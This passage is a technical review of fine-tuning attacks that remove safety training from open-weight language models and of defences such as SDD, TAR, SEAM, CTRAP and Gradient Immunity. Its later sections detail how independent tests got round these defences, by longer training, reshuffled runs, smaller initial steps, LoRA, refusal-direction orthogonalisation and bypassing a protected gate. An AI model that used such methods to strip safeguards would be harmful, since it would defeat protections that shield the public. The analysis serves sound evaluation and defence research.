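| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this region a *narrow safety basin*. We would expect the harmful direction to be the dangerous one, since training optimized it to break safety. But a basin that looks wide in one direction can be dozens of times narrower in the direction an attacker takes, which is another reason not to judge durability from a map of random directions.

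AsFT is also a defence that penalises movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. In an ablation, this penalty lowered harmfulness, while penalising movement along the alignment direction had no effect. This contrast is less informative than it looks because, if nearly all of an attack's movement is at right angles to the alignment direction, penalising movement away from that direction is almost the same as penalising all movement.

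In a variant of the method that needs no unaligned model, Yang, Zhang and colleagues used harmful data to find harmful directions and steered fine-tuning away from them. With training data that contained 10% harmful examples, the share of unsafe answers fell from 14.8% to 9.0%, averaged over five dataset sizes. If every attack had to follow one known line, blocking it should have worked much better, although a stronger penalty might have helped. Different runs seem to share part of their direction but can also reach harmful behaviour in other ways.

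### A small number of sensitive directions

A model can survive a large random change to its weights but not a small deliberate one. Springer and colleagues explain how this could happen if only a few directions mattered for safety. If a model has $n$ weights and $d$ sensitive directions, a random step puts on average a share $d/n$ of its squared length into those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is one part in 3 million. A random step would therefore have to be enormous to do damage, while an attack can put much of its movement into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which changing a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, but changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

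For their own measurements, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and compressed them by random projection. In each part of the network they plotted, a few of the remaining directions had most of the curvature. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another language model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, it scored 1.38 when trained on maths problems, 3.65 when trained on bad medical advice, and 4.51 when trained on openly harmful examples.

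Overlap with the sensitive directions mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. The exception was a selection of 100 innocent-looking instructions, which raised the rating to 3.70 without an unusually high overlap score. The score also grows with the square of an update's length, so some of the separation may reflect how far each model moved rather than in which direction.

In Assumption 1, the line leads to a single harmful model, and pruning experiments make that somewhat more plausible. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments that pruned the weights a model uses to produce harmful text. In all three models compared, the weights behind different kinds of harm overlapped more with each other than with the weights behind answers to trivia questions. Pruning also removed harmful output with less loss of general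 usefulness in aligned models than in their pretrained versions. So a model may not need a separate harmful end point for each kind of request. But the overlap doesn't show that different attacks move the weights in the same direction, because two attacks can change the same weights in opposite ways.

### Why the path probably bends

The theory of Springer and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that training runs straight. If $g$ is the gradient at the start and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature, then for small training times $t$ the movement is approximately

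$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

The first term gives a straight line. The second bends the path unless $Hg$ points in the same direction as $g$ or in the opposite direction, which would be a coincidence in a large network.

The earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1 shows how strong the effect can be. The first step takes the steep weight to its target, and later steps change only the other weight. The path is L-shaped, so extending the first step in a straight line would lead away from the solution.

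This example is exaggerated, since a short attack may use only the first part of a gentle curve, and optimisers such as AdamW even out the steps. But it suggests that Assumption 1 is least reliable for attacks that stop early, which is also where it has the most content.

### Going past the safe end

Several groups have extrapolated in weight space, though mostly away from harmful behaviour. Jain and colleagues took the change $\Delta W$ that safety training made to an instruction-tuned model and applied a multiple of it:

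$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{instruct}}+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the model before safety training, and $\alpha=1$ gives the safety-trained model. Across ten tested values up to 1.5, the internal signals for safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart as $\alpha$ grew, including beyond 1. The same trend appeared in Llama-2 when moving from the pretrained model to the chat model, although that step includes much more than safety training.

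For the artificial language, raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the supervised model harder to jailbreak with little loss on safe inputs. It did not bring the same improvement for DPO or unlearning, so extrapolation can fail even when the path up to $\alpha = 1$ is well behaved.

They also found why moving along the path has little effect on how the model handles safe inputs. The weight change from safety training has a large effect on the network's signals for unsafe inputs and almost none for safe ones, and what it adds to those signals is nearly at right angles to anything the earlier weights could produce. This supports the part of the straight-line picture that says moving weights between a safe and an unsafe version can change refusal while general ability stays roughly the same.

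These distances are short compared with the tenfold stretch that Assumption 1 requires at $\lambda=0.9$. Stretching a change to 1.5 times its length corresponds to $\lambda=1/3$, meaning the attack has already covered two thirds of the distance.

LoX, a 2025 method, extrapolates a language model's safety update to make the update harder to fine-tune away. If attacks move the weights at right angles to the alignment direction, moving the starting point along that direction doesn't lengthen the attacker's route much. Extrapolation would then help mainly if the basin is wider at the new starting point.

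Other methods start by training a harmful model. In *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), the defender fine-tunes a copy of a model on harmful data, subtracts the original weights to get a "harm vector", and then subtracts that vector from the model to be protected. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) uses the same idea. In the two-weight example, with the original at (2, 1) and the harmful model at (6, 9), the harm vector is (4, 8). Subtracting a quarter of it gives (1, −1), which is $\lambda=1.25$ on the line, beyond the safe end. Both methods keep only the largest entries of the vector, to limit the damage to other abilities. If that leaves (0, 8), subtracting a quarter of it gives (2, −1), which is not on the line.

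### Moving an attacked model back

WiSE-FT suggests an obvious repair for a model that has lost its safety in fine-tuning, which is to mix it with the original. Under Assumption 1, merging back raises $\lambda$. If safety falls like a step, a partial merge should restore it either almost completely or hardly at all, depending on whether the merge brings the model back inside the basin. If the basin's edge lies a fifth of the way from the original model to the fine-tuned one, the merge has to undo at least 80% of the change, and how much of the new skill survives depends on how unevenly that skill is spread along the path. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could use this repair, as could a user who lost the safeguards by accident, but someone who removed them on purpose would have no reason to merge.

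*Safe LoRA* (2024) describes a more selective repair. For each layer, let $V$ be the aligned weights minus the unaligned ones. The method replaces a LoRA update $\Delta W$ with

$$\frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}\,\Delta W$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. The intention is to keep only the part of the update that agrees with the alignment direction. After an attack with 100 harmful examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this brought the harmfulness rating down to 1.055 on a scale from 1 to 5.

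The formula also has a simpler effect on the update's size. For a square matrix, it multiplies the update by a factor whose average over all directions is the typical size of an entry in $V$. If the aligned and unaligned weights typically differ by 0.001, most of the update shrinks about a thousandfold or more, and the model ends up almost where it was before the attack.

Another result in the paper fits this explanation. The repair worked about equally well whether the unaligned weights came from the pretrained model or from a harmfully fine-tuned one, even though Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the two choices give almost perpendicular directions. If the repair depended on the direction of $V$, the choice should have made a difference.

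The observation behind Panacea, another method from 2025, is harder to reconcile with the straight line. Even a random change to the weights of a harmfully fine-tuned model can restore its safety, though the model then performs worse on the task it was fine-tuned for. The behaviour changes even though $\lambda$ stays practically the same, since a random change is almost at right angles to the line between the original and the attacked model.

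Peng and colleagues had seen something similar with jailbreak prompts written for particular models. Slightly perturbing the weights of Llama-2 made these prompts much less successful, though only six were available for that model, and only four of those worked before the weights were perturbed. Harmful behaviour may itself occupy a small region of weight space that noise can move a model out of. A simpler explanation is that noise damages the model in general, leaving some answers too incoherent to count as unsafe. The loss of task performance supports this second explanation, and a test that scores both harmfulness and capability at each noise level could distinguish between the two.

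### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies tests Assumption 1 itself. They measure behaviour between two models, around one model, or beyond the safe end, while the assumption concerns what lies beyond an attacked model whose training stopped early.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could save the weights at several points during a long attack, then multiply an early version's change from the original by two, four or ten. They would measure harmfulness and general capability at each scale and compare the results with those of the versions that trained for longer. This requires evaluations but no additional training. Nobody knows the best possible score on the attacker's task, but the best result from many long attacks would be a reasonable substitute for judging what counts as "near-optimal".

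Researchers could use the same saved weights to measure how much the path bends. If the weight change after 10% of the steps points in nearly the same direction as the total change, a straight line is a good approximation for that attack. In the run through (5, 1), the cosine between the early change and the total change is only 0.45.

The outcome would also affect how durability should be measured. If extrapolating the weight change from a short attack reliably produced a near-optimal harmful model, the number of training steps would be a poor measure of how long safety lasts, because simple arithmetic could replace most of them. If it produced a broken model, the attacker would have to run the whole attack, and only experiments with long training could show how much training that takes.

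## Defences and the results their authors report

A developer who publishes a model chooses the weights an attacker starts from and, through training, can also influence how the model behaves at nearby weights. The developer can therefore defend the model in two ways, either by trying to keep its behaviour close to the original however much the attacker trains it, or by letting the training proceed and making the resulting harmful model useless.

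Zloczower and colleagues call these strategies *anchoring* and *self-destruction*. Their survey covers fifteen defences, of which twelve aim at anchoring and three (SDD, SEAM and CTRAP) at self-destruction.

### Four loss templates

The survey also groups the defences into four templates by the loss that the defender minimises before release. All four start from an alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}} = L_s + L_c$, where $L_s$ is the safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful prompts, and $L_c$ is the capability loss. $L_h$ is the harmful loss, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between terms.

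The first template makes alignment withstand small disturbances:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \gamma\,L_c(\theta)$$

The defender looks for weights $\theta$ at which the alignment loss stays low under the worst disturbance $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta$. A defence called Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations, and another, VAA, disturbs its weights. The training does not cover disturbances outside $\Delta$. In the two-weight example, the harmful model at (6, 9) is about 8.9 units from the original at (2, 1). If $\Delta$ contains every move of up to one unit, the defence covers the line between them only from $\lambda = 1$, the original model, down to about 0.89.

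The second template removes information that an attacker could build on:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\,L_h(\theta) + \alpha\,R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$$

The minus sign rewards a high harmful loss, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the activations that the harmful data $D_h$ produce. RepNoise, the main example, pushes those activations towards random noise.

In the third, the defender rehearses the attack:

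$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \gamma\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

The simulated attack may last one step or many. $R$ penalises whatever the defender doesn't want in the resulting model $\theta'$. The defence is anchoring if $R$ penalises progress on harmful data, and self-destruction if $R$ penalises a model that still works.

The fourth adds a term that ties harmful learning to the loss of general ability, where $D_c$ is ordinary harmless data:

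$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

These formulas simplify a good deal. SEAM's loss has no capability term and SDD trains only on harmful prompts, yet both defences preserved their models' benchmark scores. Zloczower and colleagues, however, write that every defence in the survey includes the capability loss, because a defender who dropped it would release a useless model.

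In every template the defender has to assume a finite limit on the attacker, such as a maximum disturbance or a number of simulated steps. Zloczower and colleagues infer that enough training will take the model past that limit. Their inference is a good reason for suspicion but isn't a proof, because a defence that reliably wrecks the model within the first few steps, as SpecDef does at its highest settings, doesn't need to cover later steps.

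### How SDD works

SDD replaces refusals with good answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues took harmful prompts in 14 categories from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, and paired each with a random answer from Alpaca or LIMA, two public sets of ordinary instructions. For example, a request for help with bullying a child online might be paired with a short biography of J.K. Rowling.

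Random pairing could occasionally produce a useful answer, such as a passage on chemistry after a question about explosives. To filter out such pairs, they used SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They drew another answer when the cosine similarity between the prompt's list and the answer's list was too high.

The defence uses ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 pairs, with 500 steps of 24 examples each, or one and a half passes through the data. A developer can add it after pretraining, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It doesn't require simulated attacks, which makes it simpler than most of the other defences.

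### Does unlearning one answer damage the others?

Chen and colleagues expect an attack to make SDD's high-quality answers less likely, and so to reduce the quality of the model's answers to all prompts. The second effect doesn't follow from the first, because a language model's probabilities depend on the prompt. An attack can make the Rowling biography less likely after a question about bullying without making it less likely after a request for a biography of J.K. Rowling.

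Even after the harmful prompt, very little has to change. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If an attack lowers the probability of the biography's first token from 0.9 to 0.001, the whole biography becomes 900 times less likely, even if the model predicts every later token as well as before. The attacker's data contain harmful answers but no biographies, so no example directly trains the model to continue a biography badly.

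Damage can still spread to benign prompts, because the same weights handle all prompts. In a simple example, a model chooses between a good answer and a bad one, and the log-odds of the good answer are $s$ on benign prompts and $s + t$ on harmful ones. Initially $s = 2.94$ and $t = 0$, so the model gives the good answer 95% of the time on both. An attacker trains on harmful prompts until the good answer's probability there is 5%, which requires lowering $s + t$ by 5.89. If only $t$ can change, the probability of a good answer on benign prompts stays at 95%. If both can change, gradient descent moves them equally, so $s$ falls to zero and that probability drops to 50%.

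How much a real model shares between harmful and ordinary prompts is an empirical question, but standard safety-trained models seem to share very little. Their refusals are also fluent English, and attackers routinely train them away with almost no loss of ability. Harmful answers are fluent too, so training on them does not push the model to unlearn fluency. SDD might behave differently because it trains the model to treat harmful prompts much like ordinary ones, which could make the two harder to separate. This mechanism is a guess, but it seems more plausible than the one in the paper.

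The argument also depends on the attack's effects generalising selectively. According to Chen and colleagues, the attack makes harmful answers more likely only for prompts in the attacker's data, while the loss of quality spreads to prompts outside that data. But in Qi and colleagues' attacks on ordinary models, compliance spread readily to new prompts.

One could test this argument directly by measuring a model's loss on the Alpaca and LIMA answers, given their original prompts, before and after an attack. If the argument is right, the attack should raise that loss much more in a model with SDD than in one without it.

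### What the SDD experiments found

The main results are for Llama2-7b-chat:

| Harmful examples in the attack | None | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness rate, unprotected | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Harmfulness rate, SDD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average rating (1–5), unprotected | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |
| Average rating (1–5), SDD | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.57 | 1.57 |

The harmfulness rate counts only answers with the maximum rating of 5, so the row of zeros doesn't rule out harmful answers, as Chen and colleagues themselves point out. An average rating of 2.57 could mean that just over half the answers got a 4 and the rest a 1, or that nearly all of them got a 2 or a 3. SDD also doubled the average rating before any attack, presumably because the judge rates an irrelevant answer as worse than a refusal.

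The sample may be very small as well. The benchmark has 330 prompts, but the judge probably rated only seven answers per test, or a small multiple of seven, because SDD's four averages all match whole numbers of sevenths (15/7, 15/7, 18/7 and 11/7). If it rated seven, a model that gave maximally harmful answers 35% of the time would still score 0% in about one test out of 20. The row for the unprotected model matches the figures Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so it probably comes from their paper and the full set of prompts.

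The capability results are clearer. The model's MMLU score was 46.4 without SDD and 47.0 with it. Malicious fine-tuning then lowered the protected model's score to 29.3, while fine-tuning on ordinary conversations raised it to 49.1. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the protected model fell from 33.0 to 13.8 after malicious fine-tuning. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The OpenBookQA score is well below that, which suggests the damaged model is systematically biased toward wrong options.

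The paper gives no MMLU score for an unprotected model after the same attack, so the harshness of the attack could explain part of the drop. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since Yang and colleagues' attack lowered Llama-2-13B-Chat's MMLU score by only 0.1 points, and the unprotected Llama-2 in the SEAM experiments below lost at most two points of average accuracy.

SDD was weaker on Llama2-7b, which had only been pretrained. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate was 18.1%, compared with 43.3% for the unprotected model. MMLU fell from 45.8 to 25.8, which is close to guessing.

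Answering a dangerous question with someone's biography is odd for the user and doesn't make clear that the model has declined. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a variant that puts a fixed statement before every irrelevant answer, beginning "I refuse to answer your question for responsible and ethical reasons". The variant refused explicitly more often than either SDD or the original model, and resisted attacks about as well as SDD. This is slightly awkward for the unlearning argument, because an attack can avoid the whole answer by making the fixed opening less likely, without making the good text after it any less likely.

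### Booster and TAR

Booster is an anchoring defence built on the third template, with a simulated attack of a single step. If $g$ is the gradient of the harmful loss, Booster penalises how much that loss would fall after a step of fixed length $\alpha$:

$$R = L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) \approx \alpha\,\lVert g\rVert$$

The approximation holds for short steps, and it shows that Booster mainly flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so early training makes little progress. An attacker can respond by using a larger learning rate or by training until the model leaves the flat region.

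Booster's scores in papers on rival defences vary widely. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama2-7B with small amounts of harmful data hidden in a harmless dataset, and Booster cut the average share of harmful answers from 22.7% to 3.1%. With purely harmful data, the share fell only from 34.2% to 25.2%. After 500 harmful examples on Gemma2-9B, another open model, the share was 66.9% with Booster and 65.5% without. Booster's first author is also an author of *CTRAP*, so these are not hostile tests. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama2-7b, ten harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate with Booster from 0% to 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for the unprotected model. Booster's better result on mostly harmless data fits the mechanism, since a small share of harmful data produces a weak harmful gradient and leaves the model in the flat region for longer.

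TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) extends the rehearsal from Booster's single step to many. The defender first installs a safeguard, then repeatedly fine-tunes copies of the model on harmful data and adjusts the original so that the safeguard survives at points along each simulated run. For dangerous knowledge, the objective is high entropy, so that the attacked copy spreads its probability over many tokens and gives little useful information. For refusal, the objective is a continued preference for refusing. The longer rehearsal covers more of the attacker's path, but its length is still fixed before release, and each update takes much more computation.

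When Chen and colleagues applied TAR to Llama2-7b-chat, the harmfulness rate was 3.3% before the attack and 56.7%, 33.3% and 60.0% after fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The protected model did slightly worse than the unprotected model with 10 examples and better with 50 and 100. TAR's results are all multiples of one thirtieth, so they may come from only 30 prompts, which would partly explain why the rate fell at 50 examples and rose again at 100.

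### SEAM

The strongest experimental case for self-destruction comes from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Their defence, SEAM, makes the gradients for harmful and benign data point in opposite directions. If $g_a$ is the harmful gradient and $g_b$ the benign one, a small attack step $-\eta\,g_a$ changes the benign loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,g_a\!\cdot g_b = -\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

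When the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so learning from harmful data makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM's full loss is

$$L_{ul} + \alpha\,L_{up} + \beta\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term raises the harmful loss, so an attack needs more steps and does more damage as it proceeds. The second trains the model to refuse harmful prompts. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, which take far too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect by moving the weights slightly and recomputing the gradients.

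They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. In the table, harmfulness is the average score from a classifier, and capability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. The figures after attack are averages over 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, unprotected | Capability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, SEAM |
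|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Highest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

After malicious fine-tuning at the two highest learning rates, a model defended with SEAM collapses and writes strings of commas and short words. At the three lower rates, it keeps much of its ability but still refuses harmful requests, so SEAM combines anchoring with self-destruction.

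Unlike Chen and colleagues, they tested whether the coupling causes the collapse. When they made $\beta$ 100 times smaller and repeated the attack at the fourth learning rate, harmfulness rose to 67.5 and capability stayed at 47.3, so the opposing gradients seem to cause the collapse.

The defence looks weaker on models other than Llama-2. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its capability is above 30. No fine-tuning attack in their main tests on Llama-2 met that standard. But Llama3-8b reached a harmfulness of 12.6 with a capability of 35.5 at one learning rate, and Llama3-3b reached 17.5 with 40.4 at another. Both count as compromised, although the paper describes the results on these models as strong robustness. Llama-2 also met the definition in a test where the attacker used seven categories of harm that the defender hadn't trained on (11.7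 and 49.7 at the lowest learning rate). Qwen2.5-3b reached a harmfulness of 52.5, but its capability was near the level of guessing. All of these harmfulness scores except Qwen's are far below those of the unprotected models.

An attacker can also try to lower the harmful and benign losses at once, which is possible unless their gradients are exactly opposite. If the cosine between the gradients is −0.5, a step halfway between the two descent directions lowers each loss at half the rate of its own steepest descent. At −0.9, the rate is about 22%. Wang and colleagues tried two such attacks. In one they added a benign loss with up to a fifth of the weight of the harmful one, and in the other they mixed up to 20% harmful examples into benign data. Harmfulness scores rose in both but stayed just below 10. The two series of scores are almost identical, which may be a copying error. Neither test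 covers an even balance between the two losses.

They also tested slower, longer attacks, with learning rates far below those in the table and up to 50,000 steps instead of 250. Harmfulness reached at most 9.9, with a capability of 39.2, and longer runs ended in collapse. This is better evidence of durability than most defences have, although it covers only one model and one dataset.

SEAM did not stop a different kind of attack, *orthogonalisation*, which edits the weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusal. This attack involves no training on harmful answers, so it doesn't trigger SEAM's defence. It succeeded on 98–99% of prompts, with or without SEAM. Further training on more varied refusals cut this to 36%. In weight space, the attack moves the model away from its original position in a direction that SEAM doesn't protect.

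Wang and colleagues also stress that a collapsed model is hard to repair. Fifty epochs of further training on 10,000 examples raised capability only from 24.5 to 25.8. However, an attacker with open weights does not need to repair the model, because they still have the original download and can start again with different settings, losing only one training run.

### CTRAP

CTRAP makes the collapse explicit. During alignment, the defender simulates one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to output the same token, such as "error", whatever the context:

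$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \gamma\,L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_h(\theta)\big)$$

$L_{\text{collapse}}$ is the average negative log-probability of that token on ordinary dialogue. The defender wants the released model to work normally, but a model a short way along the interpolation line in the harmful direction to produce only errors.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for hosted fine-tuning services, where they assume an attacker controls only the data. When they increased the number of harmful examples from 100 to 500 on Gemma2-9B, the share of harmful answers rose from 7.1% to 65.5% without CTRAP and from 2.7% to 11.3% with it. The protected model's share was still 2.5% at 300 examples, so the defence had begun to weaken by the end of the test. Across three models and both purely harmful and mixed data, CTRAP cut the average share from 25.1% to 4.0%. Benign fine-tuning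 still worked, with average accuracy on grade-school maths at 40.7% both with and without CTRAP.

How well the defence works depends on how closely the simulated step matches the real attack. In one test, the share of harmful answers rose from 2.2% to 12.2% with $\alpha$ ten times smaller, and to 10.5% with $\alpha$ ten times larger. An attacker who has the weights can choose a training method that the simulated step imitates badly.

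The evidence that the model collapses is weaker than it is for SEAM. Yi and colleagues show one sample answer that turns into repetitions of "error", but they don't run general capability tests on the attacked models. They also plot the collapse loss and interpret its rise during harmful training as a sign that the collapse has been triggered. By their formula, however, the loss falls when the model outputs the error token, so the low value they report during benign training would mean the model had collapsed then. Either the plot shows some other quantity or the description is backwards.

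### Withholding part of the model

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) changes the threat model instead. The developer releases most of the weights for anyone to train but protects a small component, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring layers. The paper considers small attacks, with about 100 harmful examples on one graphics processor, and excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component. The defence therefore does not cover Chen and colleagues' attacker, who can change anything.

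The protected component sits after the last main layer of the network. For each token, it multiplies the list of internal values $h$ by a number that depends on $h$, and an adapter then undoes the multiplication:

$$y = (hWh^{\top})\,h, \qquad h = y\,(yWy^{\top})^{-1/3}$$

The fixed matrix $W$ selects directions that a reference set of harmful texts barely uses, so $hW$ is close to zero for those texts. Because every term in the first layer's gradient contains $hW$ or its equivalent, Huang and colleagues conclude that no training signal from harmful examples can reach the earlier layers.

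This argument fails because of the adapter, since two operations that cancel in the forward direction also cancel in the gradient. For example, if $h$ is a single number and $W = 1$, the first layer cubes it and the adapter takes the cube root. At $h = 0.1$ the slopes are 0.03 and about 33.3, and their product is exactly 1. The same holds when $h$ contains more than one number, whenever the adapter is defined. The training signal is instead blocked by an extra rule, which computes the ratio $\lVert hW\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ and discards the gradient if the ratio is at or below a threshold. An attacker who writes the training software could leave that rule out, so the defence depends entirely on the assumption that nobody can bypass the protected component.

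Under that assumption, the attack success rate didn't change in six combinations of model and dataset. In one, Llama-3.1-8B with the JailbreakBench prompts, it stayed at 1%, while the same attack raised the unprotected model's rate to 74%. But the defender's reference set included the attacker's training examples, and the threshold was high enough to block every example in that set. No training signal reached the trainable layers, so the model could hardly have changed.

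On BeaverTails, the hardest of the three datasets, the gate's threshold also prevented users from training on 21% of safe examples with Qwen3-14B and 31% with Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues then kept the threshold fixed and trained the protected Qwen3-14B on harmless data unlike the reference set. After training at low and moderate learning rates, the gate still detected all the harmful examples, but after training at the highest rate it detected none.

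## Independent tests with longer and more varied training

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from their designers, who also chose the attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found a wide gap between designers' results and those of independent tests. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but in tests by other groups, the best methods resisted several hundred.

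Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to each of four open chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Four of the defences aim at anchoring (Vaccine, VAA, Booster and SAM-unlearning) and two at self-destruction (CTRAP and SDD). The attack used LoRA to train each model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails for three epochs (3,375 steps). They ran it at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness as the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new prompts, and capability as average accuracy on their four multiple-choice tests.

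This attack is deliberately simple. Zloczower and colleagues didn't adapt it to any defence, and the harmful examples came from a collection that SDD's designers also used to build their defence. A real attacker could do better, so failing this test is much stronger evidence against a defence than passing it would be in its favour.

In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the defences often didn't delay it much. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

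### The exceptions

Other runs at the highest learning rate ended quite differently:

| Model and defence | Final harmfulness | Capability at release | Final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear case of a defence that held, as harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the undefended Zephyr had a capability of 0.664, and guessing would score at least 0.25 on these tests. VAA had removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing before the attack began, so few developers would want to release the defended model. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that a longer attack might still succeed.

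In two of the runs, the defences did roughly the opposite of what their designers intended. CTRAP is meant to make an attacked model collapse, but on Zephyr the model lost only an eighth of its capability while its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. VAA is meant to keep a model refusing, but on Qwen3 the model's capability fell instead, almost to the level of guessing. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmful training raised capability, perhaps because it repaired some of the damage from the defence.

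### What a curve shows that one score cannot

A test with a fixed attack measures harmfulness after only one amount of training. Suppose two defended models both have a harmfulness score of 0.05 after 100 steps, but after 3,000 steps one still scores 0.05 and the other scores 0.50. Their defences would look equally good in a 100-step test, although only the first would stop an attacker who had a few hours to train the model.

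A score taken at the end of a long attack can also be misleading. VAA on Qwen3 peaked at 0.363 but finished at 0.241, and an attacker who saved checkpoints during training would keep the most useful one. Defenders therefore need to consider the attacker's best checkpoint from the whole run, judged on harmfulness and capability together.

Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, also learned years ago to test defenses against longer attacks. Zloczower and colleagues cite their advice to double the number of attack iterations and check that the attack doesn't succeed more often. Few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

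Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with one random seed and one dataset, so small differences between the defences' curves mean little. They varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples the attacker had. They chose the settings for four defences partly by scores on the same 600 questions they later used to measure capability. They didn't test RepNoise or any other defence that is meant to remove harmful information from the model's activations.

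### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested RepNoise and TAR in an earlier study, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the models, code and attack settings that the two defences' designers had published, and at first changed almost nothing.

Training software normally shuffles the examples, so two runs of the same attack can end differently. RepNoise's designers had turned shuffling off. When Qi, Wei and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs at two of the three learning rates left the protected Llama-2-7B-Chat about as harmful as the unprotected model.

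Qi, Wei and colleagues tested a version of TAR that is meant to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from relearning knowledge useful for biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which the protected model starts at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. TAR's designers had reported that two attacks recovered none of the knowledge and that a third reached about 45%. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

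Security depends on the attacker's best run, because an attacker can always start again from the downloaded weights. If an attack works 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of five attempts works is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%.

Replacing the designers' training code with a widely used library made the attacks on both defences more reliable. Because of a bug, RepNoise's code computed the loss on padding tokens as well as on the answers, which presumably weakened the attack. 75% of RepNoise's test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

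Smaller steps at the start of the attack were enough to overcome TAR. With some of the original settings, the first gradients were so large that the loss shot up and the model broke. The smaller steps avoided this, and the model relearned the material smoothly. TAR's training had included long simulated attacks, but Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that its protection depended on instability in the first few steps. If so, TAR worked rather like SpecDef, though not by design.

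The designers summarised TAR's performance as an average over 28 attacks, which also hid a known weakness. Only two of the attacks used LoRA, which had largely broken the defence in the designers' own tests. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is still below 28%.

Neither defence seems to have removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on material its designers had wanted it to remember, which shouldn't have contained the dangerous knowledge, also restored most of its WMDP-Bio score. An early version of TAR went from about 25% accuracy to above 45% without any training when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

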